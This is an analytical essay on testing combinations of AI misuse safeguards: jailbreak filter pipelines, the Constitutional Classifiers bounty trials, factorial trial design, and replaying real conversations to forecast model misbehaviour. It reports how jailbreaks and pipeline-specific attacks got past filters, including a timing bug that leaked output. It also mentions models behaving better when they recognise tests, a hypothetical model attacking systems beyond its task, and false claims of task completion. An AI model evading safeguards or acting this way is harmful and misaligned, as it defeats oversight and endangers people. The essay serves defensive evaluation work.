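A much larger comparison, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026), is more favourable to layering. It covers 19 attacks and 15 defences, which filter the request, change it before the model receives it, or filter the answer. Luo and Han picked five attacks that worked well on undefended models, and counted an attack as successful on a harmful request if any of a fixed number of attempts got through.

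Most of the tests of protection used Vicuna and GPT-3.5. The best single defence, an input filter, reduced attack success by an average of 79.9%. The combination recommended for security has two input filters, a reminder to behave responsibly added to the request, and three output filters. It reduced attack success by 97.4%, but lowered a measure of answer quality by 9.2% and added about two seconds of delay. A version with two input filters and two output filters reduced attack success by 94.6%, with a quality loss of 7.8%. A lighter pair of input filters, for developers with little computer memory available, reduced it by 86.7%.

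Luo and Han then tested the three combinations on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with a different set of harmful requests. The combinations' average reductions stayed high, but results differed greatly between attacks. The table also gives the success rate of the most successful attack against each combination.

| Combination | Model | Average reduction | Most successful attack | Harmless prompts refused |
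| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two input filters, reminder, three output filters | GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 0% | 7.6% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 96.3% | 16.5% | 8.0% |
| Two input filters, two output filters | GPT-5.4-mini | 92.3% | 1.0% | 8.0% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 96.1% | 13.0% | 7.2% |
| Lighter pair of input filters | GPT-5.4-mini | 90.4% | 21.5% | 1.2% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.8% | 57.0% | 1.2% |

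For a decision about release, the worst case is more useful than the average, because an attacker can choose the most effective attack. On GPT-5.4-mini, the second and third combinations have almost the same average reduction, but the best attack succeeds on 1% of requests against one and 21.5% against the other. The average gives all five attacks equal weight, including one that succeeded only 2% of the time with no defence.

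The combinations do add protection, and Luo and Han report enough detail for a rough check of whether they add as much as the parts would predict. On Vicuna, one attack succeeded 48% of the time against the two input filters alone and 11% against the two output filters alone. Multiplying these rates gives about 5%, close to the 4% measured with all four filters together. Against the same filters and model, a different attack succeeded 19% and 56% of the time, respectively. Multiplying gives about 11%, but the measured rate was 20%, nearly twice the estimate, so adding the output filters gave no extra protection against that attack.

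The two studies tested different filters and attackers, so their results conflict less than they first appear to. Luo and Han had several strong filters to combine, while Alotaibi and Ahmed had one. Luo and Han chose their attacks by how well they worked on undefended models, and they acknowledge that this may have missed attacks suited to particular defences. The omission could matter a great deal. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attack designed for pipelines succeeded 71% of the time against a pipeline that had 0% attack success in ordinary tests. The 97.4% reduction is therefore good evidence of protection against known attacks that people reuse, but weaker evidence of protection against someone who studies the pipeline first.

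### Choosing the best safeguard at each stage

Testing every combination of 15 defences would require a large number of experiments, so Luo and Han first kept only the configurations at each stage that reduced answer quality least. They then tested those against the five attacks, chose preferred configurations for each stage, and combined only these across stages.

Choosing the best filter at each stage can fail to produce the best pipeline. Suppose the best input filter and the best output filter each miss 10% of harmful requests, and 8% get past both. If the second-best filters each miss 15% but only 1% get past both, the pipeline built from the best filters misses eight times as many harmful requests as the one built from the second-best. Luo and Han acknowledge that their method finds the best overall combination only if the stages are independent, and they suggest searching across all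 the stages together as future work.

The reminder is a mild example of a defence whose value depends on what else is in the pipeline. It reduced attack success by only 18.1% when used alone, so a developer ranking all the defences by their separate scores would probably have dropped it. Adding it to the two input filters and three output filters cut the success rate of the attack that was hardest to stop from 19% to 5% on Vicuna and from 15% to 6% on GPT-3.5. But adding it to two output filters alone left the average reduction at 83.7% and made answer quality slightly worse. The reminder's own component trial could not have shown this difference. It was still selected because the procedure keeps candidates from every stage.

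The order of defences can matter as much as the choice of defences. Luo and Han combined the reminder with a set of example refusals, which also go into the model's input. On GPT-3.5, one attack succeeded 78% of the time when the reminder came first and 22% when the examples came first, though the better order also reduced answer quality more. Alotaibi and Ahmed had only argued that a different order makes a different system, and Luo and Han's result is an example. The best sequence of three input changes reduced attack success by 27.6% on average, less than the 30.5% from the better order of two.

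### Mistakes in the assembly

A combined trial can reveal an ordinary engineering fault. *The Price of Safety* (2026) describes tests of four defences for AI agents that store information in memory. When the researchers wrapped all four around the same memory store, the one that reorders search results lost access to the store and failed on every question. They fixed this before the reported runs. The fault was easy to notice because it caused a crash, but they warn that a silent failure could have passed for a valid result.

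Two blocking safeguards that don't affect each other should never miss more attacks together than the better one misses alone, and checking for this can catch some silent failures. One of Luo and Han's results breaks this rule. Their two input filters stopped every attempt of one attack when used alone, on both Vicuna and GPT-3.5, but 3% got through when two output filters were added after them. Variation between runs or a fault in the setup seems more likely than a real loss of protection, and 3% is too small to affect the broader findings. In a developer's own tests, though, such a result would be a reason to inspect the pipeline before trusting its score.

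### Two safeguards inside one model

Combining safeguards can also help when both are part of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied models whose weights anyone can download. Their developers cannot rely on external filters, because users can run the models without them. The researchers removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They also used circuit breaking, which is further training that disrupts the model's internal activity when it processes dangerous material.

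Data filtering held up through long periods of further training, whereas circuit breaking soon stopped working even when the further training used harmless text. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone gave it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, supplying a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well, but models with circuit breaking did not.

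Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave better protection than either alone against some of the attacks, and about the same results on the other tests. This is what the theory of diverse safeguards predicts. Filtering keeps the model from learning the material, while circuit breaking makes it harder for the model to use material it has learned, so they tend to fail in different circumstances. However, no model, including those with both safeguards, withstood an attack that combined two of the attack methods.

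The researchers also tried another safeguard, adding documents with deliberately false information about biological threats to the filtered data. They expected this to suppress the dangerous knowledge further, but it gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the threat-related questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess more answers from clues in the questions. If so, the higher scores reflect a weakness in the test more than new dangerous knowledge. The models were small and the questions were only a stand-in for real biological risk, so the experiment is better evidence that two safeguards can complement each other than of how much they would protect a more capable model.

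## How medicine and engineering test combinations

O'Brien and colleagues compared models with data filtering, circuit breaking, both or neither. Medical researchers call this design a factorial trial. They test every on/off combination of the parts, so they can see whether one part works differently when another is present. Drug companies and aerospace engineers have tested combinations for much longer than AI developers, and drug regulators have written down which comparisons they expect.

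### Two safeguards, four tests

Suppose a developer attacks a model with no safeguards, with each of two safeguards alone, and with both. The attack success rates below are invented.

| | Without B | With B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without A | 60% | 30% |
| With A | 20% | 18% |

Attack success is 60% with no safeguards, 20% with A alone and 30% with B alone. If the reductions multiplied, the rate with both would be 60% × 1/3 × 1/2 = 10%. The measured rate is 18%, so A and B appear to stop many of the same attacks. Statisticians call this departure from the predicted rate an interaction. B lowers attack success by 30 percentage points on an undefended model, but by only 2 points on a model that already has A.

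The four rates alone do not prove that overlap is the cause, because B might also weaken A in some way. A developer can check this by recording which requests succeeded in each test. Whether A and B interact also depends on how the prediction is made. If the pair had let through exactly 10%, as multiplication predicts, there would be no interaction in terms of ratios. But there would still be one in terms of differences, because A would have removed 40 percentage points without B and only 20 with it.

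About 300 attempts per configuration would usually be enough to detect that the pair does worse than the 10% prediction. Finding out whether B adds anything to A takes many more, because the tester has to distinguish 18% from 20%. The tester needs about 6,000 attempts in each of the two configurations for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

AI testers can send the same stored request through all four configurations, whereas a patient in a drug trial usually receives only one of the four treatments. Reusing requests removes the variation between them from the comparison, so testers need fewer. This advantage shrinks when an attacker writes new prompts for each configuration.

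A four-way test could also settle whether the refusal instruction and the perturbation vote caused the 23 extra refusals in Alotaibi and Ahmed's full pipeline. Running their harmless prompts with neither safeguard, with each one alone and with both would show how many of those refusals the two can produce without the rest of the pipeline.

### Seven safeguards, 128 combinations

Each additional safeguard doubles the number of combinations, so seven safeguards have 2⁷ = 128 combinations. With 300 attempts per combination, a full factorial trial of one attack and one order of safeguards would take 38,400 attempts.

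A fractional factorial trial tests a chosen subset of the configurations, such as 16 of the 128. The tester runs all 16 combinations of four safeguards and uses fixed rules to decide when the other three are on. For example, the fifth could be on whenever an odd number of the first three are on. With well-chosen rules, each safeguard is on in eight configurations and off in eight. The tester can then separate each safeguard's average effect from every pairwise interaction, provided that interactions among three or more safeguards are small.

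However, this design sorts the 21 pairs of safeguards into seven groups of three, and the tester cannot tell apart the interactions within a group. Under the rule above, the first and second safeguards have matching settings (both on or both off) in exactly the configurations where the third and fifth do. If attack success is unexpectedly high in those configurations, either pair could be responsible. To find out which, the tester needs extra configurations or a good reason to rule out one of the pairs.

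A very strong filter, such as Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model, makes the design less informative. The filter would be on in eight of the 16 configurations, and too few attacks would succeed in those eight to reveal much about the other six safeguards.

Developers can also add safeguards one at a time until the pipeline is complete, or test the complete pipeline and then each version with one safeguard missing. With seven safeguards, either approach needs only eight configurations. In the two-safeguard example, the two approaches produce very different estimates of what each safeguard contributes.

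| Method | Reduction credited to A | Reduction credited to B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add A, then B | 40 points | 2 points |
| Add B, then A | 12 points | 30 points |
| Leave one out of the pair | 12 points | 2 points |

When the developer adds safeguards one at a time, the credits sum to the pair's full 42-point reduction, but the first safeguard added gets all the credit for the reduction they share. When the developer instead leaves out each safeguard in turn, neither gets credit for the shared reduction, so the credits sum to only 14 points. If two filters are near-duplicates, removing either one changes almost nothing, and a developer who therefore removes both as useless could lose most of the protection.

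Leaving one safeguard out is still the more useful of the two for a pipeline that is about to go live, because it shows what would happen if that safeguard stopped working. When Alotaibi and Ahmed removed the guard, attack success rose from 2% to 57%. But each estimate compares only two configurations, with 300 attempts each. The 16-configuration design compares 2,400 attempts with a safeguard on against 2,400 with it off. Its estimates are more precise, but they average over many combinations that nobody would deploy.

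### What drug regulators ask for

Under section 300.50 of the US Food and Drug Administration's *Drugs for Human Use* regulations, each drug in a two-drug prescription pill must contribute to the claimed effects. The doses must also make the combination safe and effective for a significant group of patients who need both drugs. A component may qualify by making the main drug safer, more effective or harder to abuse.

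The FDA adopted the rule in 1971. In the Federal Register (2015), it proposed extending the rule to nonprescription combinations, with waivers where the required testing would be infeasible, medically unreasonable or unethical.

By this standard, the developer would have to show what safeguard B adds to A, so B's 30-point reduction on an undefended model would not be enough. The six safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed combined with the guard would also be hard to justify, since they mainly added false refusals. A developer could defend a seemingly redundant safeguard by showing that it stops a different kind of attack, but would have to test it against that attack.

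The FDA's guidance *Codevelopment of Two or More New Investigational Drugs for Use in Combination* (2013) recommends trial designs for companies developing two new drugs together. The agency generally prefers a factorial trial but adjusts the design to what patients can safely take.

| Situation | Groups to compare |
| --- | --- |
| Each drug works alone, and patients can take them separately | Both drugs, A alone, B alone, and standard care or placebo |
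| Patients cannot take the drugs separately for long enough | Both drugs, and standard care |
| A works alone, and B does little except in combination | Both drugs, A alone, and standard care |

In the first situation, researchers can stop the single-drug groups early if those drugs are clearly much less effective than the combination. In the last, the weaker drug generally needs no separate trial beyond early safety studies. Luo and Han's reminder to behave responsibly is similar to this weaker drug.

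The FDA reserves joint development, in which companies skip the separate trials of each drug, for serious diseases. It also expects a strong biological reason for combining the drugs, early evidence that the combination works better than each drug alone, and a compelling reason why the company can't develop them independently. One such reason is that a single drug would quickly lead to resistance. The agency warns that joint development generally provides less information about each drug and may therefore carry more risk. If an unexpected side effect appears and researchers can't tell which drug caused it, they may need further studies before the final trials.

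The FDA made an exception for an Ebola treatment from the drug company Regeneron, according to a later item linked from The Pink Sheet's *Co-Development Guidance Gives More Attention To IND, NDA/BLA Submissions* (2013). Regeneron could not test in patients how much each of the treatment's three antibodies contributed, because the disease is so lethal and resistance might develop. The FDA accepted nonclinical evidence instead.

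In its 2025 draft guidance, *Development of Cancer Drugs for Use in Novel Combination*, the FDA highly recommends a randomised factorial trial. It accepts that records of individual patients from another trial may sometimes replace a single-drug group, but only if the patients and methods of measurement are comparable. It considers published summary figures useful only for suggesting hypotheses. The attack success rate that a vendor publishes for its filter is also a summary figure, and shouldn't replace a test of that filter in the developer's own pipeline.

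Most of these exceptions exist to protect patients from ineffective treatments. A stored request that gets past a single filter in a laboratory harms nobody, so AI developers have much less reason to skip the separate tests before release. This reasoning does not extend to switching off safeguards for live users, which could cause real harm.

### Screening the parts, then testing the package

Behavioural scientists have a similar problem with programmes made of several parts, such as counselling, text messages and medication for people who want to stop smoking. Linda Collins and her colleagues developed the multiphase optimization strategy to address it. Researchers first choose the candidate parts and set a limit, often on cost. They then screen the parts in a factorial or fractional factorial trial and select the set that works best within the limit. Finally, they compare that set with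 a control group in an ordinary randomised trial.

An AI developer could use a maximum false refusal rate as the limit. Unlike Luo and Han's stage-by-stage selection, a factorial screen can reveal interactions between stages before anything is eliminated.

The final trial is necessary partly because a 16-configuration screen leaves 112 combinations untested, and the best one may be among them. The configuration that performs best in the screen is also likely to have benefited from luck. If all 16 had a true attack success rate of 10% and the tester made 300 attempts on each, the lowest measured rate would typically be about 7%. Using a fresh set of requests in the final trial would remove this bias.

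### Ariane 5 flight 501

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after its launch sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a navigation unit that engineers had reused almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

One program in the unit aligned its sensors before lift-off. On Ariane 4, the program kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that ground staff could restart the countdown quickly after a late pause. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets could share software. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, a value related to that speed became too large for the program to store as a 16-bit number, and the error shut down the unit.

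The backup could not take over because it ran the same software on the same hardware and had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

The unit had passed rigorous tests and flown successfully on Ariane 4. But the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of its specification, and nobody tested the unit under the new flight conditions. Engineers also simulated the complete flight using much of the real equipment. They had planned to include the navigation units, but in 1992 they decided to use software stand-ins, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified. The Board called their reasons technically valid but saw a definite risk in assuming that separate tests or earlier flights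 had validated such critical equipment. It concluded that including the unit in the simulations could have exposed the failure.

An AI developer could make the same mistake by placing an old filter in front of a new model and relying on the filter's old score. Replaying stored filter decisions in a combined trial to save computing time would be like using the stand-ins. The backup unit is an extreme case of correlated failure, as a second copy of the same filter would be.

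Before the Ariane 501 rocket accident, the tests at each level covered only what tests at the previous level could not. The corrective plan in the European Space Agency's statement *Ariane 501* (1996) added deliberate overlap between tests of components, rocket stages and the whole system, with real equipment wherever possible.

### Hazards between working parts

Some accidents happen even when every part meets its specification. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. Sensors on the spacecraft's legs were supposed to detect landing so that software could shut down the engines. Unfolding the legs also produced a false landing signal. The software's requirements did not mention this signal, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

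Leveson and Thomas argue that engineers can analyse parts separately and combine the results only if four conditions hold: the parts operate independently, they behave the same alone as they do together, there are no feedback loops, and the interactions can be understood by examining pairs. A safeguard pipeline can violate all four. For instance, a cautionary note from a filter changes how the model behaves, and an attacker who learns from each refusal creates a feedback loop.

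Their alternative is the method that Gipiškis and colleagues recommend for AI, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. Electronic Design's *Why Current Safety Analysis Methods Fail at Covering Lethal System Designs* lists its four steps, which here follow the earlier example of an output filter and a chat window:

1. Define what the analysis must prevent, such as a user reading dangerous instructions.
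2. Map which parts control which others and what information they get back. The filter can stop the answer, and it receives text from the model.
3. Find control actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances. The filter might fail to stop a dangerous answer, stop a harmless one, or stop a dangerous one too late.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could occur. The filter might act too late because the chat window does not wait for its verdict.

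The analysis doesn't require a component failure or attack data, so a developer can begin before the pipeline is built. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies it to AI systems and includes filters, identity checks, monitoring and incident response among the interacting parts. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives a requirement that would also have suited Ariane 5: safeguards must always match the capabilities of the deployed model. If the model outgrows them, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the model can do.

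Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more. They helped develop and promote the method, so independent comparisons on AI pipelines would be more convincing. STPA also doesn't estimate how often a hazard will occur, and analysts can miss an interaction if they leave a connection off the map.

A map of how safeguards might affect each other could make a fractional factorial trial more useful. If the map shows that the first and second safeguards affect each other but the third and fifth have no plausible connection, the tester has a reason to attribute a result that could come from either pair to the first. The tester can also assign safeguards to positions in the design so that no two pairs suspected of interacting share a result.

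### Opponents that learn and parts that change

AI safeguards face attackers who look for weaknesses, a problem that drugs and rockets do not usually have. Drug developers face something similar when infections or tumours become resistant. In its 2013 guidance, the FDA said that companies could give certain hepatitis C drugs alone for three days to show that they work, but should use combinations or add the drug to an active treatment in longer studies. However, resistance arises through mutation and selection, while an adaptive attacker can plan a new approach and share it with others the same day.

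A factorial trial can allow for this if the attacker gets the same time and information to adapt to every configuration. The results then apply to that amount of effort.

AI components also change far more often than the ingredients of an approved pill. If a developer replaces one of seven filters, the results for the 64 combinations without that filter remain valid, provided nothing else has changed. The developer can test the new full pipeline and compare it with the earlier result for the pipeline without that filter. Replacing the model behind the filters invalidates all 128 results, because each depended on how the old model responded. An automated attacker can repeat a 16-configuration trial after each such change, but skilled human testers, who may find attacks that it misses, cannot work that fast.

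## Testing whole systems before release

Skilled testers can't attack 16 configurations every time a developer changes a part, so developers usually ask them to attack just one, ideally the pipeline that users will get. These trials show how hard the pipeline is to beat. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published several of them for its Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI has tried a different test, which estimates how often a new model would misbehave in ordinary use by having it answer messages that real users sent to an earlier model.

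### A prototype that held, at a price

The filters take their name from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what to allow and what to block. For instance, the rules allow a recipe for mustard but block one for mustard gas. A language model uses the rules to write many sample requests and answers, and Anthropic trains the filters on these. To cover a new danger, the company can change the rules and generate new samples.

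*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports the first trial. One filter checked each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and another scored the answer as the model wrote it and could cut it off. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack this prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They received ten dangerous questions and a description of the system. Anthropic offered them up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get detailed answers to all ten questions.

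Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), though this may be too high because it relies partly on their own accounts. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nine contained such answers to more than six questions. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total.

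The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a partial one would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues chose the goal because a person without expertise would need reliable help with many steps to make a weapon. In their simple model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting ten in a row is about 0.6% if the steps are independent. But the steps may well not be independent, and an attacker might find a missing answer elsewhere, so Willison's objection is still partly valid.

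The prototype was also unusable as a product, since it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. Anthropic then built an improved version with smaller filters and a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. This version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and running costs by 23.7%. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. But the 183 participants had spent their thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak on the prototype, and they never attacked the version with the tolerable refusal rate.

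One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a bug that let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the output filter had flagged the answer. This is a real case of the fault in the earlier chat-window example. The filter correctly flagged the answer but the system acted too late, so a component trial of the filter could not have found the bug.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts against weaker versions of the system. The attack success rate was 16% on a model without safety training, 14% with that training, 2% with the input filter added and 0.5% with both filters. The 16% rate is low, probably because participants had altered the questions so much that many no longer asked for anything harmful. The output filter was added last, so its small contribution may greatly understate what it could block by itself.

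### Five days without a breach, then four in two days

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the filters. Participants tried to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people took part, working roughly 3,700 hours in total across more than 300,000 chat interactions.

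Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had found a borderline one. If the company had closed the demonstration after day five, it could have reported no breach in about 2,600 hours, assuming people worked at an even pace. Anthropic had announced prizes on February 5, which may have increased effort, but participants had also had more time to learn, and the results can't separate the two effects. The four winners received $55,000 between them.

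The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly set them off and update the filters.

The grader made some mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, including 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of all outcomes. This share is small, but the trial's result depended on a handful of successes, so the company re-graded the submissions of the two people who had passed question seven but not question eight.

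### Four later versions

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of a filter system that Anthropic put through paid attack trials. The oldest judges requests and answers separately, so it can miss harm that is visible only in the two together. An "exchange" filter reads them together but costs more to run. A two-stage version reduces that cost by having a small exchange filter screen everything and pass only suspicious cases to a larger one. The final version, which Anthropic calls production-grade, replaces the small filter with a probe that reads Claude's internal activations.

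In the table, a high-risk breach is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. A universal breach gets answers to all eight. Running costs are relative to those of the oldest design.

| Version | Testers' queries | High-risk breaches | Of which universal | Traffic refused | Running cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
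| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange filter | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage exchange filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then exchange filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production-grade version and found one high-risk breach, which took 30 hours to find. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, this version adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The 87% drop in refusals that the post claims is relative to the 0.38% from 2025. Relative to the 0.073% in the first row, the drop is about a third, and the two versions in between refused even less.

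Only the drop in cost is certain. Breaches per query fell by almost three-quarters from the first version to the last, but the last version had only one breach, which is too few for a reliable rate. If the two versions were equally easy to break and breaches came at random, the last would do this well or better about 15% of the time. Pooling the three versions that read requests and answers together gives stronger evidence. They had 8 breaches in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the separate filters, and chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 5% of the time.

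The filters also protected three different Claude models across the trials, and before the last two trials Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and changed what it paid for. Some of these changes probably made breaches easier to find and others harder, so the comparison between versions is rougher than it looks in the table.

A two-stage design can miss more than its better filter would alone, unlike the pairs of blocking filters in the earlier examples. In the production-grade version, the larger filter sees only what the probe sends on, so it cannot catch anything the probe misses. Anthropic therefore made the probe sensitive. It sent about 5.5% of ordinary traffic to the second stage, which cleared roughly 99% of that.

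The second stage combines the probe's score with the larger filter's, and Anthropic had good evidence for this choice from about 7,000 stored attack exchanges. The probe's scores correlated less with a text filter's scores than two text filters' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe with a text filter also stopped more attacks than averaging the two text filters. This supports the theoretical case for combining different kinds of safeguards, although the researchers tuned the weights on the same exchanges used for the comparison. Equal weights did almost as well, so the tuning probably mattered little.

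### Did the testers attack what users got?

The robustness and usability results for the production-grade version mostly come from the same system. Testers attacked the filters on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model the filters were built to protect, and the 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real Sonnet 4.5 traffic. During that month the filters ran in shadow mode, recording their decisions without enforcing them. This is a big improvement on 2025, when one system was robust and a different one was usable.

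Anthropic has also continued testing as its models change. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* says that on May 22, 2025, participants in an earlier programme would move on to attacking the filters on the new Claude Opus 4.

However, the trials cover only the middle of the pipeline, leaving out account checks and monitoring. Participants had permission to attack, so blocked requests did not count against them. Cunningham and colleagues excluded from their totals any user whose refusal rate was 5% or lower, because such users might not have been attacking. In ordinary use, an account with frequent refusals could prompt an investigation long before its owner found a breach. The trials therefore probably understate the pipeline's strength against someone with one account, but the omission may make less difference against someone with many.

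### What "no breach in N hours" supports

If testers found universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of one per 1,000 hours, they would still go 3,000 hours without finding one about 5% of the time. A trial with no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours is therefore reasonable evidence, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the rate is below one per 1,000 hours. In general, when a trial finds none, the upper limit on the hourly rate is three divided by the number of hours tested. For the 1,736 hours on the production-grade version, that limit is about one universal jailbreak per 580 hours.

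Even when a test finds no breach, those limits leave room for breaches after release. If 50 attackers each spent 100 hours on a system with one breach per 1,000 hours of attack, they would find five breaches in total, on average. Any attacker who found one could then share the method with people who had spent no time looking.

The calculation also counts every hour equally, but an attacker's hundredth hour is probably worth more than the first. The only universal breach of the exchange filter took 100 hours, by the finder's own estimate. Participants in the prototype trial averaged about 26 hours each, and those in the public demonstration about 11. If 170 people each work for 10 hours, the trial totals 1,700 hours, but nobody has enough time to find a breach that takes 100.

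Testers' skill can matter more than the hours they spend. The two-stage version withstood 569,000 queries in the bounty programme without a universal breach, and a conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* called it production-grade based on that result. But according to a footnote in the January 2026 paper, expert testers from outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty result was accurate for the people who took part but did not predict what better-equipped attackers could do.

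Payment affects what testers look for. In the prototype trial, participants earned their money once an answer had half the detail of an unprotected model's, so they had little reason to continue to full detail. Anthropic later raised the top reward to $35,000, added a bonus for especially detailed answers, and moved money from partial breaches to universal ones. These changes give testers more reason to look for the worst failures but less reason to report partial breaches, so a lower count of partial breaches may not mean that the filters improved.

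Greater access helps attackers. Anthropic gave later participants free use of the model, practice questions and the criteria for grading them. Criminals would have none of this help, so a trial without a breach is stronger evidence that the safeguards work. When testers do find a breach, the help may mean they found it sooner than criminals would.

An attack that gets past the filters can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a difficult science test while applying two of the attacks that worked on the older filters. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one and to 49% under the other. Someone who uses such attacks may therefore get much worse instructions than the model could otherwise provide, though the gap between the two figures suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

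### Stating the claim before the test

The UK's AI Security Institute recommends that developers decide what they are trying to show before collecting evidence. Its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out a five-step plan.

The developer first states what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and what assumptions this claim relies on. It then lists the safeguards. Some stop the system from producing harmful content, others keep attackers from getting access, and a third group keeps the rest working over time, for example by updating filters when new attacks appear. The developer then gathers evidence, using outsiders either to run the tests or to check its own, and plans regular reassessments. It then decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the original claim. The Institute would like outside experts to criticise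 that justification, and sees value in publishing it with sensitive details removed.

Anthropic did the first step well. It named a specific harm (detailed help with weapons), a type of attacker (someone without expertise) and a measure of success. Its trials give much less evidence about access, and none tested how fast Anthropic could repair a filter after a breach, because the filters stayed fixed during testing.

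The principles don't specify how many hours of testing are enough, and no single number could suit every danger. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. To make that argument, a developer has to explain why, say, 1,736 hours is enough for the harm in question.

### Testing with some filters switched off

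Evaluators sometimes test a model without some of its filters, as OpenAI did in its jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra. Suppose an outside evaluator turns off a new model's cyber filters and gives the model a legitimate task in a simulated network, and in 30% of runs the model also attacks a computer outside the task.

This would be worrying evidence about the model, but it wouldn't show how often the released product would do the same. Customers would get the model with its filters on, and perhaps with a monitor that can halt unauthorized actions. Those safeguards might stop nearly all such attacks or only a few. A filter that checks for malicious requests could easily miss such an attack, since the user's request was legitimate. A filter that checks the model's actions would have a better chance of catching it.

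Running the same tasks again with every safeguard on would answer the question, and comparing the two results would show how much the safeguards contribute. Even then, the rate would apply only to the evaluator's tasks. If those tasks gave attackers more opportunities than customers' work usually does, the rate in real use would be lower.

A test without the filters is still worth doing because it shows how much the filters have to stop and what a customer might face if they failed. Quoting 30% as the deployed system's failure rate would be a mistake, but so would ignoring the result because the deployed system has filters.

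### Replaying real conversations

Neither attack trials nor tests like this one show how often trouble occurs in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's attempt to measure that before a model's release. The method has five steps:

1. Pick messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
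2. Have the new model write the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the live product.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Use another model to count each known kind. Its share of the replies becomes the forecast.
5. After release, count again in real conversations with the new model and compare.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and false claims about having finished a task. The conversations came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, with identifying details removed. The researchers excluded business accounts, programming tools and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts provide little information about those uses.

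Another advantage of replays is that models are less likely to recognise them as tests. Models often recognise tests that people write by hand, and may behave better because of it. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each set of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replays was much closer to the rate for real conversations than to the rates for conventional tests.

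### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's usual alternative is a set of difficult prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. The prompts cover nine kinds of forbidden content, so over three upgrades there were 27 changes to predict. In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of those cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%).

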